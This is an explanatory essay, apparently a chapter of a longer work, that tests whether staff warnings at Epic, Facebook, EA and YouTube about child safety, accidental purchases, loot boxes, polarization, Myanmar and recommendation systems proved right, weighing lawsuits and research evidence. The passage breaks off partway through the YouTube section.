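Staff at game companies warned about accidental purchases and about strangers threatening children over voice chat. It is fairly easy to tell whether they were right, because a $500 charge or a threat leaves less room for argument about harm than a teenager's TikTok habit does. The dispute over loot boxes, which are random prizes that players pay for, is closer to the one over compulsive use of social media.

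### Fortnite's voice chat

Epic Games launched Fortnite in July 2017. The game is free, and its Battle Royale mode puts each player in a match with up to 99 others. In a 2019 survey, 53% of American children aged 10 to 12 said they played it every week, compared with 33% of teenagers aged 13 to 17. Emails from Epic's staff about the game's risks became public in December 2022, when the government sued Epic and quoted them in the US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2022).

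In August 2017, weeks after Fortnite launched, Epic's director of user experience emailed the company's leaders to ask for "basic toxicity prevention". The director wrote that "surely a lot of kids" were playing, and urged Epic to "avoid voice chat or have it opt-in at the very least". In October Epic switched voice chat on for everyone in Battle Royale. It added a setting to turn the chat off, but put it in the middle of a long settings page.

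Within two weeks, a well-known gamer verbally harassed a young player in front of thousands of live stream viewers. An Epic employee wrote, "We honestly should have seen this coming", and added that such situations were "bound to happen" with voice chat on by default, but Epic kept that setting.

In June 2018 the user experience researchers tried again with a better argument. They had compared the controls in many other games, and had also found that most Fortnite players didn't use voice chat with strangers. Having it on by default therefore exposed these players to abuse for little benefit, and if it were off by default, anyone who liked talking to strangers could still switch it on. The lead researcher also pointed out that when Riot, another game company, made its text chat opt-in, players sent as many messages as before but toxicity fell. Epic's executives praised the work as "very well-researched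 and thoughtful", but the team "got no traction".

Fortnite players could turn voice chat off, but the setting was easy to miss. One Fortnite programmer watched a 10-year-old nephew play with the television muted because the family had not found the setting and knew no other way to silence other players.

Children did encounter the abuse that the staff had expected. According to the US Department of Justice, parents and players sent Epic many support tickets about adults who had coerced or blackmailed children they met in the game. In May 2018 an employee counted 834 tickets from the previous year that contained the words "kill myself" and 485 that contained "suicide". Some came from players who had been told to kill themselves. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson* (2022) describes three criminal cases in which men met children through Fortnite and then sexually exploited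 them or arranged to meet them. In at least one case, the man and the child had talked over the game's voice chat.

This evidence doesn't show how common abuse was. The ticket counts are tiny for a game that had more than 400 million registered users by 2022, but few people who suffer abuse write to customer support, and a search for two phrases misses most kinds of abuse. It also picks up people who were joking or angry about something else. Epic's staff had predicted that voice chat with strangers, left on by default, would expose children to abuse, without saying how often, and they were right on each point.

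Epic introduced parental controls in June 2019 but left voice chat on by default, even for children who told the company they were under 13. The settlement of December 2022 changed this by requiring Epic to keep voice and text chat off for children and teenagers unless they or their parents turn it on. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, Epic also agreed to pay a $275 million penalty for collecting children's personal data without their parents' consent. The size of the penalty therefore does not measure how much harm voice chat did.

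The government chose which emails to quote, and no court tested its account because Epic settled. This selection matters less than it did for the Instagram surveys, because the director's email came before the harassment and much of the evidence of harassment came from players, parents and criminal courts.

The researchers also predicted that an opt-in system would reduce abuse and keep the conversations people wanted. Riot's experience makes this plausible. Checking it for Fortnite would require Epic's figures on chat and abuse reports from before and after the change.

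### Fortnite's missing confirmation screen

Epic makes most of its money from Fortnite by selling costumes, dance moves and other decorations. Players pay for them in V-Bucks, a virtual currency they buy with real money. In a second complaint, the FTC alleged that Epic had charged people for things they had not meant to buy.

Epic saved the account's payment card by default, so until 2018 a child could buy V-Bucks on a parent's card by pressing a few buttons. Players who already had V-Bucks could also spend them by accident. On phones, the preview button was very close to the purchase button. On the PlayStation, the square button bought some items but only previewed others. Some players reported purchases while the game was loading or waking from sleep mode.

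Epic's staff proposed a remedy for each problem. A fraud and risk consultant recommended asking for the card's security code before each charge, because this "prevents kids from using mom's credit card without her permission". Epic eventually did so, but only after billing cardholders for millions of V-Bucks transactions. Another employee called the lack of a confirmation screen "a bit of a dark UX pattern", meaning a design that tricks users. Epic rejected the screen partly because it might reduce "impulse purchases".

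That objection shows that Epic expected a confirmation screen to stop some sales. The screen would have stopped accidental purchases and ones that people regretted within a second or two. Epic may have cared mainly about the regretted purchases, but it could not keep those sales without also keeping the accidental ones.

Epic received more than a million complaints about unwanted charges, and the FTC put the total charged at hundreds of millions of dollars. The number of complaints probably understates the problem, since Epic made refunds hard to get. An employee who helped design the refund process said he had put the link in an obscure place in an "attempt to obfuscate the existence of the feature", and reported that no player had found it in the latest round of testing. When he asked whether to make it easier to find, a superior replied, "it is perfect where it is at". Epic also locked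 the accounts of people who disputed charges with their card company. When the FTC's complaint came out, players could still buy some items with a single press, according to the National Law Review.

In 2023, the FTC finalized an order requiring Epic to pay $245 million in refunds. FTC (2025) reports 629,344 payments totaling more than $72 million in December 2024, and 969,173 payments totaling more than $126 million in June 2025. The average across both rounds was about $124 per payment. Fortune (2025) reports that about $47 million then remained. *Fortnite rolls out refunds worth $126 million, and you could be next* (Pocket Tactics, 2025) quotes the claims website as saying that more payments were expected in 2026.

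These sums are at best a rough measure of the harm, because the settlement fixed the total in advance, some claimants may only have regretted their purchases, and some people with valid claims never applied. But nearly 1.6 million payments and over a million complaints leave little doubt that the staff were right about the problem and its cause.

### "Friendly fraud" on Facebook

Facebook had the same problem years earlier, when millions of people played games such as Angry Birds and Ninja Saga on its site. It stored a user's card number after any purchase, even of an advertisement, and a child could then spend money with one click. Staff called this "friendly fraud", meaning an unauthorized charge by someone the cardholder knows.

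Parents sued Facebook in 2012, and the company settled in 2016. The lead plaintiff, Glynnis Bohannon, had let her 12-year-old son charge $20 to her card for the game Ninja Saga. He spent nearly $1,000, according to WNYC's *Advocates Ask FTC 'To Hold Facebook Accountable' For In-Game Purchases By Kids*, although the court's settlement order says $610.40. In January 2019 a court unsealed internal records from the case at the request of Reveal, an investigative news outlet. A letter to the FTC from the Consumer Federation of America (2019) and other advocacy groups reproduces some of those records.

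In one of these records, an insider's prediction mostly failed. In 2011 a Facebook analyst examined what minors had spent, expecting a large percentage to go back to the cardholders through refunds or chargebacks (payments reversed by the card company).

| Accounts belonging to minors | Number | Amount spent | Share refunded or charged back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by staff as possibly too young | 3,447 | $755,000 | 39% |
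| Other accounts with a stated age of 13 to 17 | 84,030 | $3.6 million | 12% |

The analyst was right about the flagged accounts, which made up about 4% of the total. Facebook kept 88% of the money from the other accounts, and the analyst took this as support for the company's existing refund policy.

The conclusion was too reassuring, partly because Facebook routinely refused refunds and some parents never noticed the charges. More importantly, as the analyst acknowledged, the study left out children who used an adult's account. Those children were the main problem in Angry Birds. In February 2012 its maker, Rovio, asked Facebook why players were getting refunds on 5 to 10% of what they spent. Facebook's staff found about 93% of the refunds were for friendly fraud. The children, whose average age was five, had been playing on a parent's or grandparent's account. Nearly all the parents knew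 about the game but assumed purchases would require a password, as they did on Apple's devices.

By then Facebook had tested a remedy. In autumn 2011 it made some minors enter the first six digits of the stored card before they could spend more than $75 at once. One employee wrote that this "should keep kids from running rampant" with their parents' cards. According to The Daily Beast's *Facebook Could Have Stopped Young Kids From Spending Millions on Games*, the rate of chargebacks and refund requests was 27.8% among these minors and 39.9% in a control group that could still buy with one click.

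A reduction of about 30% is a good result for such a small change, and it supports the staff's account of the cause. If children had understood that they were spending their parents' money and had the card at hand, typing six digits would have made little difference. Facebook never introduced the check, as its director of risk and payment operations testified in 2014.

Facebook's reason for dropping the card-digit check is less clear than much of the coverage suggests. *Memos* (2019), a news report on the unsealed records, says that Facebook rejected protective measures for fear of losing revenue. The Daily Beast notes that the released papers give no reason for dropping this particular check. In the most relevant email, from February 2012, the concern is that software built to spot friendly fraud "would most likely block good TPV" (legitimate sales). That objection is sensible for software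 that has to guess which purchases are unauthorized, but weaker for a request for card digits, which an honest buyer can type in. Money was still probably the reason, because in November 2011 an employee had outlined a guide for game developers that would explain friendly fraud and "why you shouldn't try to block it".

The check would also have missed many of the youngest children, because it applied only to users Facebook believed were minors. Facebook would have mistaken a five-year-old using her grandmother's account for an adult. To protect her, it would have had to ask everyone for the digits, and it would have lost more sales.

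Facebook estimated that minors had made 14 million purchases worth $35 million between February 2008 and June 2014, an average of about $2.50 each. Most were probably harmless, but a few minors spent very large amounts, including a 15-year-old girl who spent $6,545 in 17 days. Staff called her a "whale", casino slang for a big gambler, and refused her a refund.

The 2016 settlement mostly made it easier to ask for a refund. Facebook had to add a box to its refund form to mark purchases by minors and train a dedicated team to handle these requests, but the settlement did not require the card check. In 2019 the company told NPR that it had "mechanisms to prevent fraud at the time of purchase".

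### How loot boxes work

In 2026 Epic faced a €100 million lawsuit over pressure on children to spend, rather than accidental purchases, according to GamesRadar+'s *€100 million Fortnite lawsuit claims Epic put "pressure" on minors*. Pressure is harder to prove, because a child who gives in to it intends to make the purchase. People who buy loot boxes also do so intentionally.

Players buy loot boxes with real money, often by way of a game's own currency, and the software draws the contents at random. Most prizes are common and a few are rare. If a box costs $2 and has a 1% chance of containing the item a player wants, she would need 100 boxes on average, or $200, to get it. But about 37% of players would still not have it after 100 boxes, and about 5% would not have it after spending $600 on 300 boxes. Psychologists compare loot boxes to slot machines partly because both pay out unpredictably.

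Estimates of how common loot boxes are vary widely. Europe's age-rating body found them in 2 to 3% of console and PC games, according to *Better than industry self-regulation*, a study of South Korea's law requiring companies to publish loot box odds. An academic team found them in 36% of the most-played games on Steam, a large online store. *Heavy spenders in digital games*, published in August 2026, cites surveys in England in which 40% of adolescents had bought loot boxes in the past month, and other surveys in which the share of buyers was 27% and 29%.

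### The leaked Electronic Arts presentation

One of the best-known examples is FIFA Ultimate Team, a mode in Electronic Arts (EA) football games. Players can buy packs of randomly chosen footballers to build a team. The mode brought in $1.5 billion in one financial year, 27% of EA's net revenue, according to VGC's *Leaked EA presentation says company is doing ‘everything it can’*.

In April 2021 the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported on a 54-page internal presentation about FIFA 21 that an EA insider had leaked. One slide called Ultimate Team (FUT) "the cornerstone" and said "we are doing everything we can to drive players there". *EA Funneling Players Towards Loot Boxes In FIFA, Leaked Document Says* (Allen, 2021) quotes another line, "all roads lead to FUT". GamesIndustry.biz's *Leaked EA document says FIFA 21 is driving people to loot boxes* reports EA's reply that the material had been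 taken out of context. EA also denied steering players to the mode to make them buy packs.

EA had an obvious reason to want players in a mode that earned so much, even if not all of them paid. But the quoted slides are a marketing plan and contain no claim that packs harm anyone or lead to gambling, so there is no insider prediction to check. The leaker came closer to a warning, telling CBC that EA had hidden for years behind "a layer of plausible deniability", but this was a complaint about the company's honesty rather than a forecast of what would happen to players.

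Other insiders were reassuring in public. An EA executive described loot boxes in 2019 as "quite ethical and quite fun", according to Kotaku. Peter Moore, a former head of EA's sports division, compared the packs to sports cards and took their high revenue as proof that players loved them. Revenue is poor evidence for that, because people with a gambling problem also spend a lot.

### Loot boxes and problem gambling

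Outside researchers have found that players who spend more on loot boxes tend to have worse gambling problems. *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling* (Zendle and Cairns, 2018), a survey of 7,422 gamers, found that the link accounted for about 5.4% of the variation between people (η² = 0.054), compared with 0.4% for other in-game purchases. If the link merely reflected a general tendency to overspend, it should have been similar for both kinds of purchase.

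People worried about their own gambling might have been especially keen to answer a survey about loot boxes. For *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling* (2019), Zendle and Cairns therefore surveyed 1,172 gamers who did not know what the study was about, and the figure was almost the same, at 5.1%. In *Adolescents and loot boxes* (2019), Zendle, Meyer and Over found that it was 12% among 1,155 people aged 16 to 18.

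A later meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.26 between loot box spending and gambling problems. If both followed bell curves, about 58 in 100 of the heavier-spending half of players would be in the worse half for gambling problems, compared with 42 in 100 of the lighter-spending half. The link is too consistent to dismiss, but it leaves most of the variation in gambling problems unexplained.

These studies measured each person only once, so they can't show what causes what. *Loot box engagement*, a 2022 review, found the same weakness in every study it covered. Opening loot boxes may accustom people to random rewards and lead them to gamble. People who already gamble may be drawn to loot boxes because they seem familiar. Or something else, such as impulsiveness, may lead the same people to do both.

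Researchers have since followed people over time, most directly by starting with people who don't gamble and seeing who takes it up. A team at the University of British Columbia did this with adults aged 18 to 25 in several countries. Those who had spent more on loot boxes were more likely to be gambling six months later, while spending on items with known contents did not predict gambling. A Spanish study of adolescents also found that involvement with loot boxes predicted more online gambling and more symptoms of problem gambling after six months.

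The Canadian team then tried, with difficulty, to repeat its result in *A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes* (Palmer, Brooks and Clark, 2025). They recruited through social media, and 317 people completed the first survey. The team removed unreliable answers, including 60 that probably came from bots, which left 126 people. Of those, 83 said they did not currently gamble, and 54 of the 83 completed the follow-up. The earlier study had aimed for 392 people in each group.

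In this small sample, loot box spending predicted who would start gambling only when the researchers used a statistical method that built on their earlier results, so the second study doesn't independently confirm the first. Loot box spending did predict how much money people later gambled, and that finding didn't depend on the earlier data. But people who dropped out had typically spent twice as much on loot boxes as those who stayed, so the study lost many of the players most relevant to its question. Some people who "started" gambling may also have been returning to it, because 35 of the 83 non-gamblers had gambled at some point in their lives.

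Longitudinal evidence linking loot boxes to gambling was still limited in late 2026. *Social communities in gacha gaming and adolescent problem gambling risk*, an October 2026 study of games in which players pay for random characters, cites Palmer and colleagues as its longitudinal evidence on loot boxes. The follow-up studies make it less likely that the link exists only because gamblers like loot boxes, since it appeared among people who weren't gambling at the start. But they can't rule out that impulsive people who buy loot boxes at 19 would have started betting at 20 anyway.

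### Why the warnings about chat and purchases were easier to check

Voice chat and accidental purchases harm people directly, as strangers' sexual messages on Instagram do. The abuse or the charge happens inside the game, soon after the design choice that allows it. Facebook could change one step in a purchase and count the disputes that followed, without knowing anything about the children's personalities or what they did outside the game.

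Only a comparison between similar groups could show whether loot boxes lead to gambling problems, as with the effect of Instagram on mood. A gambling problem develops over months or years, often on a betting site unrelated to the game. Most people who buy loot boxes never develop one, and some people develop one without ever buying a loot box.

Outsiders don't yet have the data to test whether loot boxes cause gambling problems, although the evidence leans towards some effect. Regulators may not need to wait for the answer. *Loot box spending is associated with greater distress*, published in July 2025, points out that causation in either direction could be a problem. If loot boxes instead attract people who already have gambling problems, game companies are still earning money from those people's difficulties.

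A game company could run a randomized trial to test whether loot boxes lead players to gamble. It could sell some adult players packs whose contents they see before paying, sell random packs to others, and survey both groups about gambling a year later. If 10% of players took up gambling without random packs and 12% with them, the trial would need about 3,800 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Palmer and colleagues struggled to find 54 people, but a company like EA could recruit the roughly 7,600 needed from a tiny fraction of its players.

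## Facebook: divisive posts, extremist groups and violence in Myanmar

Hostility between political parties has more causes than problem gambling and builds up over decades, so it is even harder to trace to one product. Facebook's staff tried to do so between 2016 and 2018, and made three claims that the company's critics often treat as one:

1. Facebook's recommendations were filling extremist groups.
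2. Ranking posts by engagement rewarded divisive ones.
3. The public was becoming more polarized as a result.

Staff could look up the first two in the company's records, because they are about what Facebook's software does. Those records don't cover the third, which is about how people feel towards each other after they put down their phones.

### How people joined extremist groups

In a 2016 presentation, Monica Lee, a sociologist and researcher at Facebook, reported that extremist content was thriving in more than a third of large political groups in Germany. Much of it was racist, conspiracy-minded or pro-Russian, and a small set of hyperactive users had an outsized influence. Most of the groups were private or secret, so few outsiders could have discovered this. Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020) made the presentation public in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Executives Shut Down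 Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*.

Lee's presentation also stated that "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools", chiefly "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover". The presentation concerned German political groups, though people often quote the 64% as a worldwide figure. Other employees told the Journal that the problem was not unique to Germany, but gave no figure for other countries.

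A count of joins also can't show how many were "due to" recommendations. Suppose 100 people join an extremist group, 64 of them by clicking a recommendation. Some of the 64 were probably interested already and would have found the group through a friend or a search. If half would have, the recommendations added only 32 members. The figure also lacks a comparison with harmless groups. If 64% of the people in gardening groups joined the same way, then recommendations were just how people found groups on Facebook, and the software had no special tendency to promote extremism.

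Facebook could have measured how much its recommendations increased membership of extremist groups by hiding group recommendations from some users at random and counting how many still joined. The closest outside evidence comes from X, formerly Twitter. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to a chronological feed or to X's own ranked feed, which also shows posts from accounts a person doesn't follow. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow conservative accounts seven weeks later. A feed algorithm can therefore change whom people follow, but following a conservative account is very different from joining an extremist group, and X is a different platform from Facebook.

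The claim about Facebook's groups is plausible, but it can't be tested without the company's data. Mark Zuckerberg said in February 2020 that Facebook tried not to recommend groups that broke its rules or were polarizing. If that worked, researchers would learn little about the recommendations of 2016 by studying today's.

### What ranking by engagement rewards

Facebook chose the posts at the top of a person's feed largely by predicting which ones she would click, like, comment on or share. A post insulting the opposing political party could rank high even if most readers disliked it, because angry replies counted as comments.

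A slide from 2018 read, "Our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness." It also included a forecast that, without intervention, Facebook would show users "more and more divisive content" to hold their attention.

Staff had also noticed that a small number of users accounted for much of the activity. Someone who interacted with 1,500 posts had far more influence over the ranking than someone who interacted with 15, and the most active accounts were much more partisan than average. Some were active for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested that they were run by bots or by people working in shifts. Carlos Gomez Uribe, who led the team responsible for the integrity of the news feed, wanted to reduce the influence of the most active accounts. Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, worried about the effect on publishers with enthusiastic followers. Zuckerberg approved the change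 but cut its strength by 80%.

In January 2018 Facebook also changed how it ranked posts to favor what it called "meaningful social interactions". Comments and exchanges between friends and relatives now counted for more, which the company said would be good for users' well-being. In memos that Frances Haugen later leaked, data scientists warned that the change was making public debate angrier, because outrage drew comments and reshares, and publishers and political parties were adapting to that. They also wrote that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties complained about the change too, but their complaints are weak evidence, since politicians have a motive to blame Facebook for their own negative campaigning.

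Outside research gives the claim better support. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which posts drew more engagement when they were sensational, moralizing, toxic or hostile to the other side. One field experiment provided causal evidence of this effect for toxic posts.

In the most direct test on Facebook itself, run during the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that these users saw almost half as much uncivil content as people with the ordinary ranked feed, but that the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Facebook's ranking was promoting incivility while holding back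 untrustworthy sources, so turning it off would have reduced one problem and worsened another.

Uncivil posts also made up only about 3% of what people with an unaltered feed saw in a parallel experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023). Hostile posts do not always draw more engagement, either. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) found that political posts on X drew more engagement than other posts, but that the most hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones.

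The evidence still supports the second claim. Facebook's staff said that the ranking gave divisive posts an advantage, and when researchers removed the ranking, much of the incivility disappeared. The forecast of "more and more" divisive content cannot be tested, because Facebook kept changing the ranking and only its own records could show what users saw each year.

### Meta's reply on polarization

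The third claim concerns what political scientists call affective polarization, the gap between how people feel about their own party and how they feel about the other one. Researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 to 100 degrees. A Democrat who rates Democrats at 75 and Republicans at 25 has a gap of 50 degrees. Affective polarization was rising in the United States long before Facebook existed, so we can't conclude from the rise alone that Facebook contributed to it.

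Meta gave its fullest answer in July 2023, when the first results of the 2020 election studies came out. Nick Clegg, its head of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that there was "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful 'affective' polarization". The word "alone" makes the claim easy to defend, because hardly anyone thinks that one feature of one website divided the country. He also acknowledged that the findings had not fully settled the question.

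Academics and Meta's researchers designed the studies together, on the same terms as the trial that found that the mood of people who quit improved slightly. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor who observed the project, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the academics' independence. Four of the experiments are relevant to the staff's claim.

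For three months, some Facebook and Instagram users had a chronological feed, which showed the newest posts first. They spent less time on the platforms and saw much less incivility, but they did not become less polarized in their feelings about the parties or their opinions on issues.

For three months, researchers removed everything that friends, groups and pages had reshared from some users' Facebook feeds. Meta had shown invitations to 14.6 million users, and 193,880 agreed to take part. The users whose feeds were changed saw less political news and less content from untrustworthy sources. Their polarization did not detectably change, and there were signs that they knew less about the news. The data scientists' memos about the 2018 ranking change had singled out reshares as a problem. They may well have been right about what was in those posts, but removing them did not detectably make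 users less hostile.

In an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, Nyhan and colleagues showed some of them less from friends, groups and pages that shared their politics. Over three months, the share of posts these users saw from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 36.2%. The share from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, because much of the space went to sources with no clear leaning. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably. The users became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw.

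*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports the political results of paying people to leave the two platforms. Five extra weeks away reduced affective polarization by an estimated 0.031 standard deviations on Facebook and 0.030 on Instagram. Neither result was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. People who left Facebook identified fewer real news events and may have been slightly better at rejecting false stories, such as a claim that millions of ballots were fraudulent.

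*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports a related experiment in which removing political ads for six weeks before the election also had no detectable effect on polarization.

### The emergency measures

Other researchers later objected that the experiment had compared the chronological feed with an unusual version of the ranked feed. During the experiment, Meta made 63 emergency changes to the ranked feed, which staff called "break-glass" measures, and the published paper did not report them. If these changes suppressed hostile or unreliable posts, the study would have understated the effect of the ordinary ranking.

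Guess and colleagues answered that they had compared the chronological feed with the one Meta was running, and that a different algorithm might have given different results. That is a fair defense of the experiment, but it helps Meta less, because Meta cited the study as evidence about its platforms in general.

The objection is weaker for the experiments on reshares and like-minded sources, because both the treated users and the control group had ranked feeds. The emergency changes would have made the feeds calmer in both groups, so the groups could still be compared. But the changes could have hidden an effect that appears only when the feed is at its worst.

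### How much a short experiment can rule out

A bigger problem is that the 2020 experiments lasted a few months, while national polarization grew over decades. The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* argues that the experiments were too small to test whether social media had contributed substantially to that growth. The estimated effect of changing the feed was under 0.03 standard deviations, while national polarization had grown by 1.1 standard deviations.

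If Facebook's ranking had steadily added 0.2 SD to polarization over ten years, almost a fifth of the national rise, it would have added 0.005 SD every three months. The smallest change in affective polarization that Nyhan and colleagues could reliably detect was 0.019 SD, nearly four times as large. Such an experiment could therefore find no effect even if Facebook had done serious damage over a decade. This doesn't show that Facebook did that damage, and the Integrity Institute gives other reasons to doubt it.

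Turning a feature off may also not undo its effects. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, people who switched from the chronological feed to X's ranked feed moved 0.12 SD towards conservative positions on policy and current events, such as the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. People who switched the other way did not move back. The researchers attribute this to the ranked feed having led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed.

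If the same thing happens on Facebook, an experiment that turns ranking off will miss much of ranking's effect. But the explanation is uncertain because the two groups had chosen different feeds before the study began and may have differed in other ways. Neither switch changed affective polarization, so the study is better evidence that X's ranking influenced opinions than that it made people dislike each other.

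### Experiments that changed how people felt

Two other teams did change how people felt about the opposing party. Both used browser extensions to reorder feeds without the platforms' help, so they could choose exactly which posts to move up or down.

Piccardi and colleagues recruited 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024 for a study published in Science in 2025. They used a language model to check each political post for eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence or opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts that expressed at least four had made up about a tenth of what participants saw. For one week, a browser extension moved these posts far down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others'.

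People who saw fewer hostile posts ended the week 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended it 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Seeing fewer also made people less angry and sad while they were scrolling, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey. The margins of error were wide, and the 2.1-degree gain could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to 4 degrees. Still, feelings moved in the expected direction in both experiments, which would be a surprising coincidence if the posts had no effect.

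Stray and colleagues ran a longer trial, with 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit over six months around the 2024 election. They tested five alternatives to the platforms' ranking. One promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and moral outrage. Another added articles from 95 credible news sources. Averaged over all five, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Trust in other people rose slightly. Support for political violence did not change, and participants reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms.

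| What the researchers changed | Participants and length | Effect on feelings about the parties |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a third of like-minded posts (Facebook) | 23,377 people, three months | None detected |
| Paid people to quit Facebook | 19,857 people, five extra weeks | Gap down 0.031 SD, not significant after correction |
| Turned ranking on (X) | 1,206 people, seven weeks | None detected |
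| Buried hostile political posts (X) | 727 people, one week | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |
| Added hostile political posts (X) | 529 people, one week | 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party |
| Used five alternative rankings (Facebook, X, Reddit) | 9,386 people, six months | Gap down 0.027 SD |

These results conflict less than their headlines suggest, because the two estimates are almost the same size. Allcott and colleagues describe an effect of 0.031 SD as not significant, while Stray and colleagues report a reduction of 0.027 SD as a success. They disagree mostly about whether an effect this small differs from zero and, if it does, whether it matters.

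Stray and colleagues note that affective polarization in the United States has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year, so the 1.5-degree reduction they found would reverse two and a half years of that increase. This comparison may overstate the benefit, because nobody knows whether the improvement would last without the extension. But a platform might achieve a larger reduction, because the extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. The extension also couldn't change what politicians and journalists posted. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, they might stop writing posts designed to provoke.

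The trial also offers evidence about Facebook's fear that a less divisive site would be less popular. In 2018 the company's Common Ground team, which worked on reducing polarization, had called some of its own proposals "antigrowth". In the trial, people spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 19 more on X. Common Ground was right that people would use Facebook less, but the drop in this sample was tiny.

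The third claim can't be tested in its most important form, as a statement about a whole country over many years. Hostile posts seem to make people a little more hostile, and Facebook's ranking promoted incivility, so the ranking probably had some polarizing effect. But the experiments that altered or removed the ranking for a few months found no clear change in how Americans felt about each other. Staff who studied which posts the ranking promoted had good evidence about what appeared in the feed, but very little about how it affected the public.

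### Myanmar

All these experiments took place in the United States, so they can't show what effect Facebook had in Myanmar. For many people there, it was practically the whole internet, and nationalists were using it against a minority that the state refused to protect.

In August 2017, after militants attacked police posts, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people. Hundreds of thousands fled to Bangladesh. For years beforehand, Buddhist nationalists had spread rumors about Muslims on Facebook and called for violence against them. Military officers had done the same through accounts that hid their identity.

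Outsiders had told the company about the danger well before 2017. In 2013 Aela Callan, a journalist, told a senior Facebook executive about the problem of anti-Muslim posts. In 2014 a false rape accusation that spread on Facebook set off deadly riots in Mandalay. In 2015 David Madden, who had founded a technology center in Yangon, warned in a talk at Facebook's headquarters that the site could play the part in Myanmar that radio had played in the Rwandan genocide.

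Facebook lacked the staff and tools to act on this. It had no office in Myanmar and only a handful of reviewers who could read Burmese, so when users reported a post, often nobody at the company could understand it. Many phones in the country displayed Burmese with a nonstandard font encoding, which made it harder for software to recognize hate speech.

In 2018, a consultancy commissioned by Facebook, Business for Social Responsibility, concluded that the company had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence, and Facebook agreed. A UN fact-finding mission reported the same year that the site had been useful to people spreading hatred and that the company had responded slowly and ineffectively. The mission called for an independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to violence. The army planned and carried out the campaign, and nobody has established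 how many people would have died without Facebook.

Madden was an invited guest, so his warning doesn't count as an insider prediction, but it was more accurate about Myanmar than anything Facebook's leaders were saying at the time. He and Callan knew the country and the people whom the posts threatened, and data scientists in California did not. Engagement figures could not have made up for that lack of knowledge. A rumor that sets a city against its Muslim residents draws comments and shares, as any popular post does, so someone who can't read it can't tell from the figures that it is dangerous.

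The Facebook staff who studied polarization had worked mainly on Germany and the United States, where, unlike in Myanmar, the company had researchers who spoke the language and politicians who could put pressure on it. Facebook hired more Burmese speakers and removed the accounts of senior generals in 2018, a year after the Rohingya had begun to flee.

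## YouTube's recommendations and radicalization

Critics said YouTube's recommendations could turn an ordinary viewer into an extremist. YouTube suggests videos on its homepage and in a sidebar next to the current video, and its autoplay feature can start the top suggestion when a video ends. The company has said recommendations account for 70% of viewing time.

The prediction was that software designed to maximize viewing time would end up recommending extreme videos because they held people's attention. It would show each viewer videos slightly more extreme than the last, until ordinary people were watching and believing things they would never have looked for. The best-known version came from an outsider, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who wrote in 2018 that YouTube "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century".

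For the most part, people inside YouTube claimed only that its recommendation software promoted extreme and false videos. That could be true even if the videos changed nobody's mind.

### What the insiders had seen

Guillaume Chaslot, a programmer with a doctorate in computer science, began working on YouTube's recommendations in 2010. According to KQED's *Ex-Employee Says YouTube's Algorithm Favors Conspiracy Theory Videos*, he found that the algorithms were promoting videos about a flat earth and the supposed dangers of vaccines. He proposed software that would show people videos that didn't just repeat what they already believed. By his account, his manager advised against it, he went ahead anyway, and YouTube fired him shortly afterwards. He said the algorithms promoted such videos because the system rewards viewing time, and people who think everybody else is lying will spend all their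 time on YouTube.

After leaving, Chaslot wrote a program to record what YouTube recommended. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Youtube and alternative facts* (2017), a university blog post, reports his finding that, after a video on climate change, 70% of the recommended videos called climate change a hoax. The figure covers a single topic and measures what YouTube recommended, not what people watched. YouTube told KQED that the algorithm had changed since Chaslot left and was now meant to satisfy viewers, not just keep them watching.

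In April 2019 Bloomberg published an investigation based on interviews with more than 20 current and recent YouTube employees. The Daily Herald carried it as *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*. YouTube had set a goal in 2012 of a billion hours of viewing a day, rewrote its recommendation software to get there, and reached the goal in October 2016. Some engineers called what came with this growth "bad virality".

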